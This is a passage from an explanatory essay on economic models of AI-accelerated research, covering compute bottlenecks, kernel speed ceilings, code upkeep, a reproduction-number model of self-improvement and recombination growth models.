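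Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. The 2.5-fold annual figure covers only pretraining at the largest scale, while the tenfold figure covers all stages of training. With the higher figure, the return to research would be above 1 if research effort still only tripled each year. But effort may have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1.

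The last row shows that an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI gave no uplift over the first eight points and a fourfold uplift over the next eight, each of those later eight points raised productivity by about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Repeating the measurement in the same way for each new model would be more informative than one average.

Another way to estimate e does not rely on people's impressions of their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies divide their spending efficiently, e equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3. For e to reach 0.15, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3,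 and all of it if the factor is 0.15. No company publishes this share, and the estimates of the factor come from models that predate coding agents.

The value of 6.5 is uncertain too, because it depends on the assumption that better algorithms and extra computation are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found that some major improvements help large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more training computation than was available. However, researchers may have found mostly improvements that favor large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. If computation stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

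### Experimental computing power

Agents can write more experiments than a company can run. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues note similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models.

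That share shows how much computing experiments use, but not how badly a shortage would slow research. The answer depends on how well labour can replace computing. Suppose the two are hard to substitute, so that research effort equals

1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/computing),

with both starting at 1. Doubling labour raises effort by 33 per cent. Doubling it again, and then once more, adds 20 and 11 per cent. Even unlimited labour could only double effort, as in Amdahl's law. Each new generation of agents would add less than the one before, and the loop would weaken just as agents became more capable.

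Cunningham and colleagues describe only one attempt to estimate this, by Whitfill and Wu, and it was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would barely help but doubling both would help a great deal, computing tightly limits what agents can add.

Tools can loosen this limit. A kernel that halves run time allows twice as many runs on the same chips, and a method that stops weak runs early also frees chips for other runs. Companies can also buy more chips with the revenue from better models. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The estimate of 0.59 leaves out this economic loop between revenue and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower than the research loop.

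### Ceilings on what a tool can gain

A kernel that runs at 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. According to *AutoKernel*, FlashAttention-2 reached 50 to 73 per cent of peak speed on NVIDIA's A100, and FlashAttention-3 reached 85 per cent on the H100. A perfect kernel would be only 1.18 times as fast as one at 85 per cent. If attention took up 30 per cent of a training run, that speedup would shorten the run by 4.5 per cent.

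This ceiling applies to one calculation on one chip. Researchers can get around it by changing the calculation, such as by using less precise numbers or an architecture that needs less arithmetic. The computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, far more than better use of the chips alone could explain. An agent that only tunes existing kernels will soon run out of gains, but it might keep making progress if it can also find new algorithms.

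So far, agents seem to find the easy improvements and then struggle with harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study that compared what people and agents achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun. Based on interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results come from a single run, and a stronger model might get further.

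### Judgment and old code

Agents also help most where results are quick to check. A program can time a kernel in seconds, but researchers may need large training runs to judge a new architecture. If agents speed up only the work that is quick to check, the work that needs human judgment soon limits progress, again as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a growth spurt. It ends unless agents also learn to do the work that needs judgment.

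Their model leaves out the upkeep of existing code, which could also weaken the loop. Suppose ten engineers maintain a set of tools, each of which takes 2 per cent of one engineer's time. With 100 tools, upkeep occupies two engineers and leaves eight for new work. With 400 tools, it occupies eight and leaves two. In terms of the Jones model, upkeep lowers φ, because a larger stock of tools leaves less time for new discoveries.

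Machine learning code needs frequent upkeep because new framework versions can break it and it can run inefficiently on new chips, as FlashAttention did on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Agents could reduce this work, because updating old code is often tedious but easy to test. They could also increase it by producing far more code than people would have written. In the example, if an agent halves the upkeep of each tool but leads the team to build four times as many tools, total upkeep doubles. There seems to be no published estimate of which effect is larger.

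### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same kind of feedback with a reproduction number. It works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Here it shows whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle:

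reproduction number = χ × a / σ.

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Suppose one unit of capability could raise research productivity by 30 per cent but also makes further progress 20 per cent harder. If half of the potential productivity gain is realised, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2, or 0.75, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If better testing software raises the realised share to 80 per cent, the reproduction number becomes 1.2 and each improvement leads to a larger one. In this model, ordinary experiment infrastructure can matter as much as the agents' ability.

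Cunningham's group and Burtsev independently reached similar thresholds of 1, but Burtsev's model also includes the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, a small advantage can grow by a factor of at most about 1.44 a year, however many people and chips are available. Cutting the cycle to three months raises that limit to 2.07. More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone doesn't show that improvements are amplifying each other.

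The model also covers laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev lists reused software among the ways improvements spread. A field that shares frameworks, kernels and checkpoints could therefore cross the threshold before any single company does, and an estimate for one company could miss this.

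Burtsev simulated progress towards a fixed limit to show how the parts interact. Improvements get harder as the system nears the limit. The table shows how long the simulated system takes to get 50 and 80 per cent of the way. The peak reproduction numbers follow from the paper's formula.

| Gain a | Peak reproduction number | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
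| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even when the reproduction number peaks at only 0.18, the 80 per cent point arrives 22 years earlier. In every simulation where the number exceeds 1, it later falls back below 1 because progress becomes too difficult near the limit. A new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another period of amplification. Nobody has measured the gain, the hardening rate or the surviving share, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes, and the years are not forecasts.

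### When AI helps choose the combinations

The models discussed so far represent research as a single quantity. Recombination models represent which ideas people combine, so they can show whether AI changes the range of research. Weitzman saw the limit as the capacity to process potential combinations. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) ask what happens if AI helps researchers search these combinations.

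A researcher with access to K ideas can form Z = 2^K combinations, counting every possible subset. Most are useless or already known. The number of discoveries is proportional to

(Z^θ − 1) / θ,

where θ measures how well the researcher can search. As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the natural logarithm of Z, so discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of accessible ideas.

| Accessible ideas | Combinations | Discoveries, θ near 0 | Discoveries, θ = 0.1 |
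|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 30 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 150 |

Better search helps only a little when a researcher knows few ideas, but a great deal when there are many to combine. Each researcher can access A^φ ideas, a share of the total that shrinks as knowledge grows. With θ near zero, this setup reproduces the Jones model.

Agrawal and colleagues find that tools for locating relevant knowledge raise growth permanently because they raise φ, the degree to which existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries. If the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year and they never duplicate each other's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. A tool that multiplies every researcher's discoveries by the same factor speeds up growth only for a while. A framework that makes all experiments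 easier to run seems closest to this second kind of tool, while an agent that searches the literature is closer to the first.

The gain from a higher θ is temporary if, as Agrawal and colleagues assume, the growing number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology and θ returns to zero. If θ instead stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually rise without limit. The mathematics cannot establish which assumption is right for machine learning. The plateau in the METR study is more consistent with the first, though a single run is weak evidence.

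Better-chosen hypotheses still have to be tested. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) models AI as a way to rank hypotheses by their chance of success. Under some conditions this shortens the search and raises expected profits, but companies may not realise the gains without significant investment in testing capacity. For machine learning, that capacity is largely computing power for experiments. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats AI as an aid to researchers, not a full replacement, and finds that AI tools are strong at the design stage but weaker at generating questions.

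Bazzichi and colleagues add competition to a model in which companies choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances, and the innovator earns profits until a rival makes the next advance. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages companies to try them. But AI also helps rivals, and a successful distant combination opens up more opportunities for them, so the innovator may lose its lead sooner.

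As AI takes over more research tasks, companies may therefore choose more distant combinations at first and closer ones later. In the main simulation, the distance peaks when AI performs about 80 per cent of research tasks. In a second simulation, where distant successes open up more opportunities and attract more competitors, it peaks at about 25 per cent. Knowledge growth in the second simulation keeps accelerating until AI performs about 70 per cent of tasks, because more frequent discoveries make up for smaller ones. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the values for these simulations instead of estimating them from data, so the peaks are not predictions.

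Better tools could speed up research while narrowing its range, even if they make unusual experiments easier. Academic researchers compete to publish first, though they do not earn monopoly profits. A student considering an ambitious two-year project may choose a safer one if a rival with coding agents could finish the ambitious one in six months.
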